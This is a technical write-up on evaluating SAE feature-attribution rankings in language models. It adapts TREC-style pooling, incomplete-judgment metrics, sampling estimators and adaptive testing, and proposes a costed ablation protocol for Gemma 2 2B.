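The RankSHAP user study shows why a random baseline is useful. Thirty people saw five passages with word scores and tried to put the passages in the model's order. With random word scores, they reached a τ of 0.23, probably by using what they already knew about the topics. With RankSHAP scores, they reached 0.56, so a substantial part of the RankSHAP result may not have come from the explanation.

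Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, compared search models rather than explanation methods. They selected the most important sentence in each passage, had each model rerank the passages using only those sentences, and averaged the rank correlation between the new and original orders over queries. MonoElectra, the model with the best search results, scored 0.42 on the top ten, while the less accurate ColBERT scored 0.45. Feature rankings could likewise explain one language model's outputs better than another's, so methods should be compared on the same model.

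These studies provide precedents for using an estimated ground truth, looking separately at the most important features, averaging over queries and including a random baseline. Studies of SAE features, such as those by Guo and colleagues and by Xie and Al-Moubayed, have mostly reported correlations and the effects of removing selected sets of features. Using ablation effects as the gain values in nDCG, and joint ablations to discount duplicates, seems to be new for SAE features. The formulas can be applied to SAE features unchanged, but nobody appears to have tested which of them best predicts whether a ranking helps someone debug a model.

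## Choosing which features to test when testing all is too costly

The metrics in the previous section require measuring the effect of every active feature, which takes about half a million model runs for a 200-token text. Retrieval researchers had the same problem in the 1990s, when collections grew to hundreds of thousands of documents and nobody could judge them all for relevance. They judged only the documents that at least one search system ranked highly.

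### Pooling the top of each ranking

Depth-$k$ pooling has five steps:

1. Run every search system on the query and take its top $k$ documents.
2. Merge these lists and delete repeats. The result is the pool.
3. Have an assessor judge every document in the pool without knowing which system found it.
4. Count every document outside the pool as irrelevant.
5. Score all the systems on these judgments.

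The top documents from a varied set of good systems should include most of the relevant ones. For the 1999 TREC-8 collection, NIST pooled the top 100 documents from each of 71 rankings. Assessors judged 86,830 documents for 50 queries, or about 0.3% of the collection per query.

To apply this to features, the evaluator takes the top $k$ features from each scoring method, ablates only those, and counts all other features as having no effect. With four methods and $k = 20$, this requires at most 80 ablations per prompt.

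The eight-feature example shows what can go wrong. Removing A, B, C and D lowers the output score by 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other four features have no effect. The activation order starts E A F B, the gradient order starts A C D E B, and integrated gradients give the correct order. A depth-2 pool from the activation and gradient orders contains A, C and E. It misses B, so the evaluator counts B's effect as zero. The table gives nDCG at 3 for this pool and some alternatives:

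| Features tested | Activation | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.44 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 of activation and gradient: A, C, E | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Top 3 of the same two: A, C, D, E, F | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Top 2 of all three methods: A, B, C, E | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With the depth-2 pool, the gradient order looks perfect and scores higher than the ranking that is actually perfect. Integrated gradients lose credit for ranking B second, because nobody tested B. A depth-3 pool makes the error worse, because it adds D, which the gradient order ranks highly, and still misses B.

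Adding integrated gradients' top features to the pool fixes the problem. DCG at 3 depends only on a method's top three features, so if every method contributes at least its top three, every method's DCG is exact. The best possible DCG may still be wrong, but it is the same for all methods on a given prompt, so their order on that prompt is correct. The pool should therefore be at least as deep as the metric's cutoff. The main risk is scoring a method that did not contribute to the pool.

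This risk is easier to address for features than for documents. When a new method appears, the evaluator can ablate its untested top features under the original protocol, which takes 20 runs per prompt at a depth of 20. Retrieval researchers can rarely do the equivalent, because the original assessors are usually no longer available and new ones judge differently.

### How serious the bias is in retrieval

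*Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, by Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, describes pooling as inherently biased against systems that did not contribute. A standard check, based on Justin Zobel's 1998 work, treats each participant as if it were new. The evaluator deletes the relevant documents that only that participant found, then scores its system again. In the example, only integrated gradients found B. Deleting B lowers the score of integrated gradients from 1.00 to 0.97 and raises the gradient order's score from 0.80 to 1.00, so the check reveals the bias.

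The TREC-8 collection passed this check for automatic systems soon after NIST built it. But the check uses only systems that existed at the time, so it can't rule out a bias against later ones. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested for such a bias in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* They ran three neural search models and two keyword baselines on the old collection and pooled the results with 52 rankings from 1999 that had not contributed to the original pool. Assessors judged 3,842 new documents and found only 158 relevant ones. The order of all 134 rankings barely changed, with a Kendall's τ of 0.993 for average precision and 0.999 for precision at 10.

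This result supports using deep, varied pools, although the neural models were not a very demanding test. They had not been trained on this collection and ranked 51st, 84th and 96th under the new judgments. A much better model might have found more unjudged relevant documents. Averages over 50 queries also hid a large change on one of them. For that query, the new judgments added four relevant documents to the 28 already known, and one neural model moved up 53 places. Explaining a single output is like evaluating a single query, so a pool that gives a reliable average may still be inadequate.

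Shallow pools are much less reliable. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compared ways to allocate an average of five judgments per query on TREC-8 data. One system had a true DCG of 9.01. Judging only its top five documents for each query gave an estimate of 2.41. Judging a few randomly chosen queries completely and sampling randomly across all queries both gave the right value on average, but the standard deviation was 5.30 for the first method and only 0.87 for the second.

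More recently, researchers have used language models to label documents that people haven't judged. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, used human judgments for the top three documents from each system and had Llama 3.1 8B label the rest down to rank 10. They scored how well the combined labels preserved conclusions about which systems differ significantly, with 1 being a perfect score. With one relevant example in the prompt, adding the model's labels raised this score from 0.73 to 0.91 on TREC Deep Learning 2019 but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.73 on TREC-8.

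They also describe a case of circularity from TREC 2024. One team used a language model to judge the relevance of pooled documents and rerank them. The team's ranking came 5th when a language model did the official judging and 28th when people did.

The equivalent mistake for features would be to ablate a few and fill in the rest with gradient estimates. Gradient methods would then score higher simply because they match those estimates. Counting untested features as having zero effect also introduces bias, but it doesn't reward a method for repeating its own errors.

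### Metrics for missing judgments

Another approach is to change the metric so that it skips untested features. Buckley and Voorhees, in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a metric now known as bpref, which uses only judged items. If $R$ tested features are relevant, $N$ are irrelevant, and $n_r$ of the irrelevant ones rank above the relevant feature $r$, its usual form is

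$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r\left(1-\frac{\min(n_r,R)}{\min(N,R)}\right).$$

On the depth-2 pool, A and C are relevant and E is not. Both gradient methods rank A and C above E, so both have a bpref of 1, while ranking by activation puts E first and has a bpref of 0. Bpref avoids the wrong conclusion, but it can't show that integrated gradients are better, because the evidence for that is B's effect, which nobody measured.

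Inferred average precision, which Yilmaz and Aslam introduced in 2006, estimates what the untested features would add. It requires a random sample. At each relevant feature in the sample, it assumes that the untested features ranked above it are relevant as often as the tested ones. Let $k_r$ be the feature's rank, and let $a_r$ and $b_r$ be the numbers of relevant and irrelevant tested features above it. If every active feature has the same chance of being in the sample, then

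$$\text{infAP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r\left[\frac{1}{k_r}+\frac{k_r-1}{k_r}\cdot\frac{a_r}{a_r+b_r}\right].$$

If a relevant feature is at rank 5, and two of the tested features above it are relevant and one is irrelevant, the estimated precision at that rank is 1/5 + 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.73. In practice, one adds a small constant to the relevant and irrelevant counts so that the fraction of tested features that are relevant is defined even when no feature above has been tested.

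Applying this formula to a top-$k$ pool would usually give too high a value, because the tested features are more likely to matter than the untested ones. Both metrics also need a cutoff for relevance, which discards the sizes of the effects.

### Random sampling with known probabilities

Sampling can keep the sizes and remove the bias on average. Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz, in *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance*, were among the researchers who developed this approach for retrieval. The evaluator chooses features at random, records the probability $\pi_i$ that each one enters the sample $S$, and divides its measured effect by that probability. For DCG, with $g_i$ for the effect and $r_i$ for the rank, the estimate is

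$$\widehat{\text{DCG}}@k=\sum_{i\in S,\;r_i\le k}\frac{g_i}{\pi_i\,\log_2(r_i+1)}.$$

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each selected feature by the inverse of its selection probability. A feature with a one-in-five chance of selection therefore counts five times when selected, which makes up for the four times in five when it is left out. Every feature that might matter must have a selection probability above zero. A depth-$k$ pool does not meet this requirement because features outside it are never selected.

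Suppose the evaluator tests A, C and E for certain, plus one of the other five features at random. The table shows how far integrated gradients are then ahead of the gradient order in estimated DCG at 3:

| Random feature | Estimated lead |
|---|---|
| B | 1.24 |
| D | −0.28 |
| F, G or H | −0.03 |
| Average over the five draws | 0.18 |

The estimates average out to the true lead, but four draws out of five favor the wrong method. Sampling is therefore useful for comparing methods over many prompts, but not for deciding which is better on a single prompt. nDCG also requires estimating the best possible total, which adds a bias that Schnabel and colleagues say is typically small.

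Good sampling probabilities reduce the noise. To compare two rankings, Schnabel and colleagues prove that the best probability for an item is proportional to its relevance times the difference between the weights the two rankings give it. Nobody knows the relevance in advance, so they substitute a guess, and they add a small constant so that every item remains possible. An item at the same rank in both lists adds nothing to the difference. In the example, the two gradient methods both rank A first, so a comparison between them doesn't require testing A. At a cutoff of 3, testing B, C and D gives the exact lead:

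$$0.4\times0.63-0.2\times0.13-0.1\times0.50=0.18.$$

### Choosing the next test from earlier results

Adaptive methods use the results so far to decide what to test next. In search evaluation, move-to-front judges documents from one system's ranking until it finds an irrelevant one, then lowers that system's priority and continues with whichever system now has the highest priority. Losada, Parapar and Barreiro (2017), in *Multi-armed bandits for adjudicating documents in pooling-based evaluation of information retrieval systems*, treat the choice of ranking as a bandit problem, which is like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The evaluator mostly uses the ranking that has done best at producing relevant documents, but sometimes tries others in case they are better than their results so far suggest. Losada and colleagues found that this substantially reduced the number of judgments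 needed.

The measured effect of ablating a feature can serve as the reward. Many ablations can run in parallel, so it makes sense to update the choice of which features to test next after each batch of perhaps a hundred.

These methods find important items quickly, but a score computed only from what they found is biased. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Li and Kanoulas, 2017) found that move-to-front and a bandit method both underestimated the systems' scores on TREC-5 when using 10% of the judgments in a depth-100 pool.

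Their alternative chooses randomly but shifts the probabilities toward better systems. In round $t$, it picks system $s$ with a probability proportional to that system's estimated average precision, then picks a document from its ranking with a probability that falls with rank:

$$p_t(i)=\sum_s p_t(s)\,p(i\mid s),\qquad \pi_i=1-\prod_t\big(1-p_t(i)\big)^{N_t}.$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of draws in round $t$. Dividing by $\pi_i$ left almost no bias, and the estimates varied less than with fixed probabilities. The method had the lowest error once the sample exceeded about 3% to 5% of the pool. Below that, the deterministic methods did better. For ranking systems correctly, the threshold was about 10% in two collections with few relevant documents per query. Testing features is probably more like working with those two collections, because usually only a few active features matter for an answer.

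### Why the pool needs some random features

A pool works best when its contributors make different mistakes. At TREC-8, some participants had people reformulate queries and look through results by hand. These searches found 1,131 relevant documents that no automatic system had contributed to the pool. Voorhees and colleagues tried to find these documents using the neural models and the automatic systems that had not been pooled, but recovered fewer than 100.

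Gradient times activation also ranks a feature low when its effect has leveled off, because the gradient there is small. Any variant that multiplies the same gradient by something else has the same problem. A pool of features chosen by five such variants would look diverse but could still omit that feature. The evaluation would then treat the feature as having no effect and give all five variants high scores despite their error. Integrated gradients help, but they can still assign the wrong credit to features that share a path.

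The pool of features to test should include those with the strongest activations and perhaps some that a person or language model picked from their descriptions. Descriptions are poor evidence that a feature affects the output, but they can still suggest candidates because ablation will test them. The evaluator should also ablate a random sample of the remaining active features, because the other selection methods may miss important features in ways nobody anticipated.

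This sample gives an upper limit on how many features the pool missed. If none of $m$ random features has a measurable effect, with 95% confidence fewer than about $3/m$ of the untested features do. With 200 random features, that limit is 1.5%, which is still 7,800 features out of 520,000. Combining 200 tests from each of 50 prompts lowers the limit to 0.03%, or about 160 features per prompt on average. A random sample can rule out a widespread failure of the pool, but it would probably miss one decisive feature on one prompt.

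Removing the untested features in groups might reveal one with a large effect. Testing all 520,000 in groups of 100 would take 5,200 runs, and repeatedly halving a group with a large effect would narrow it down to one feature in about seven more. However, features with opposing effects could cancel out within a group, and many tiny effects could add up to look like one large effect. Nobody appears to have tested this method on SAE features.

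### Checking a pool against the full truth

Proving that a pool missed nothing requires testing every candidate. In retrieval that would mean judging the whole collection, but for features it is feasible on short prompts. The sentence about John and Mary has about 15 tokens, so with 100 active features per token, one layer has 1,500 candidates. At 100 runs a second, testing them all would take 15 seconds, and testing all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take six and a half minutes.

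If the evaluator knows every feature's effect, they can simulate any pool by hiding the effects of features outside it. They can then check whether the methods keep the same ranking, what happens when each method in turn doesn't contribute to the pool, and how deep the pool must be before the ranking stops changing. Retrieval researchers can only approximate this check.

A depth that works on short prompts may be too shallow for long ones. A 200-token text has almost 350 times as many candidates across all layers as the short sentence has at one layer, and more of them may matter. Running the full check on at least one long prompt too would be sensible, even if only at a single layer, which takes 20,000 runs.

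### Guided-AP: correcting estimates with a few measurements

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced Guided-AP, one of the two closest existing methods in interpretability. It spends a fixed number of exact patching runs on two things: measuring some components and learning how wrong the gradient is for the others. A measured component keeps its exact effect $\Delta_i$. Every other component gets its gradient estimate $g_i$ plus a learned correction $c_i$:

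$$\hat\Delta_i=g_i+c_i .$$

#### On a single prompt

The main experiments used 256 measurements for each layer. Zhang and colleagues sorted a layer's neurons by the size of their gradient estimates, divided them into eight equal groups, and measured eight neurons from each group, 64 in all. They used the median error $\Delta_i-g_i$ in this sample as the correction $c$ for every unmeasured neuron. They used the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

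They compared this with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates, for prompts with two names, factual prompts, and prompts that require a verb to match its subject:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14,336 | 17% to 26% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17,408 | 11% to 24% |
| Qwen3 32B | 25,600 | 14% to 18% |

On Gemma's name prompts, Guided-AP took 2.7 seconds per layer and left an error of 0.95% of the total size of the true effects. Integrated gradients, applied with eight points to the 256 largest estimates, took 147 seconds and left an error of 1.31%. Measuring every neuron took 125 seconds and left no error.

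A control experiment gives direct evidence for including random features, because it showed that errors among top-ranked components are a poor guide to errors among the rest. Zhang and colleagues computed the correction from the errors of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates instead of from a representative sample. This made the average error worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on Gemma's name prompts.

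Guided-AP improves the effect estimates more than it improves their ranking. It adds the same constant to all unmeasured estimates, which can't change their order by signed effect, though it can change their order by absolute size or their position relative to the measured components. Both Guided-AP and the simpler method found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Most of the benefit for ranking probably comes from measuring the top candidates.

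#### Across many prompts

The other version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the attention heads of Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 1,600 measurements across 50 prompts for each model and task. On factual prompts, adding each head's average past error to its average gradient estimate reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79%. On Qwen2.5's name prompts, the same correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured heads mainly on prompts where the gradient estimate was large.

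Past errors were also an unreliable guide to which heads to measure on a new prompt. With 16 measurements per prompt, and counting the computation used for learning, learning from past errors lowered the average error by 12% on Qwen3's name prompts but raised it by 29% on Qwen2.5's. Where learning helped, it took between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to make up for that computation.

Zhang and colleagues left testing SAE features for future work. The single-prompt version should be easy to try on the active features of one layer. The version for many prompts looks harder to adapt because most SAE features are active on few prompts, while every attention head is present on all of them. Learning each feature's typical error would take far more prompts.

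### Certified Interventional Fidelity: guarantees under adaptive testing

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses a problem with ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which assume that researchers fixed the number of tests in advance and didn't steer the sampling. Researchers often look at results while an experiment runs, stop when the results look convincing, or concentrate on cases where an explanation seems to fail. The interval can then be too narrow.

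The method, published in July 2026, starts by defining the target as an average. The evaluator states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. To sample adaptively, the evaluator draws interventions from a mixture of the stated distribution $\Pi$ and any other distribution $\tilde q_t$ based on earlier results:

$$q_t=(1-\alpha)\,\Pi+\alpha\,\tilde q_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\Pi(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)}\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha},\qquad \hat\theta_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n w_tY_t .$$

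The weight $w_t$ corrects for drawing an intervention $I_t$ more or less often than $\Pi$ would. Each draw comes from $\Pi$ with probability $1-\alpha$, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.43 when $\alpha=0.3$. The estimate is unbiased even though later draws depend on earlier results. Li and Kanoulas's estimate is not exactly unbiased, because its inclusion probabilities depend on what the evaluator drew, but the bias they measured was tiny.

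The simplest interval then has a half-width of

$$b_n=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$ over all sample sizes, so with $\delta=0.05$ there is at least a 95% chance that the interval contains the true average at every step. The evaluator can therefore check the interval after each test and stop at any time. A second kind of interval, based on a betting argument, also narrows when the scores vary little, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in many of the experiments.

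Asiaee tried the method on a small network for handwritten digits and on sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, again with two-name prompts. For the GPT-2 experiment, Asiaee restored the heads' original activations in a run on an altered prompt and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. Establishing that the set of 13 heads recovered at least 90% of this preference on average took 102 tests with the betting interval and 1,875 with the simple one.

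Adaptive sampling, which chooses tests based on past failures, needed more tests than plain random sampling in a comparison on the digit network. It took a median of 118 tests to show that a poor simplification of the network was inaccurate, compared with 88 for random sampling. To confirm a good simplification, it took 3,800 tests, compared with 1,217. There were only five runs of each, so the differences are uncertain, but the results give little reason to use adaptive sampling by default.

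The choice of $\Pi$ mattered much more. One simplification of the digit network agreed with the original 99% of the time when the test swapped each internal unit with probability 0.1, and 69% of the time when the probability was 0.5. The interval is valid for either claim, but the evaluator needs another basis for choosing between them.

Asiaee did not test SAE features either, and the method certifies an average rather than the order of features. A single ablation on a fixed prompt has no sampling error to certify. The method is more useful for certifying the average difference in nDCG between two rankings over many prompts. The simple interval would be far too wide for this. Each difference can range from −1 to 1, so bounding the average to within 0.04 takes about 4,600 prompts, even when the number of prompts is fixed in advance. The betting interval would probably need many fewer, because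 paired differences are usually small.

### A complete protocol

The following protocol compares four methods on 50 prompts of about 200 tokens in Gemma 2 2B, with one dictionary per layer. These sizes are reasonable starting points, but nobody has validated them for features.

1. Before seeing any results, fix the output score, the ablation protocol, the main metric (here nDCG at 20) and the prompts, which should come from several tasks.
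2. Ablate every active feature at one layer on ten short prompts. Use the results to check that pooling to a depth of 20 preserves the order of the methods.
3. On each of the 50 prompts, rank all active feature-token pairs by activation, gradient times activation, RelP and integrated gradients.
4. Set the noise floor with 30 inactive features and 100 random edits.
5. Ablate the top 20 pairs from each method, then 200 random pairs from the rest. Record the probability of choosing each random pair.
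6. Repeat these tests with mean ablation, and jointly remove any suspected duplicates.
7. Compute the metric for each prompt and compare methods by their paired differences. Use a confidence sequence like Asiaee's if the number of prompts isn't fixed in advance.
8. Delete each method's unique finds and score it again. Also report how many random pairs had effects above the noise floor.
9. Publish the full rankings, effects and code, so that others can test the top 20 pairs of a new method in the same way.

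The table counts a backward pass as two forward passes:

| Step | Forward passes per prompt |
|---|---|
| Activation and gradient times activation | 3 |
| RelP | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps, shared paths | 780 |
| Noise floor | 130 |
| Pool | up to 80 |
| Random pairs | 200 |
| Mean ablation of the same pairs | up to 280 |
| Joint ablations | about 20 |
| Total | about 1,500 |

Fifty prompts take about 75,000 passes, and the full check on ten short prompts adds 15,000. At a hundred passes a second, that is about 15 minutes, plus the time needed, once, to average each feature's activation over a reference text. Ablating every active pair on the 50 prompts would take 26 million passes, or three days. Integrated gradients take more than half of the computing time per prompt, so an evaluator who leaves them out could test more than twice as many prompts in the same time.
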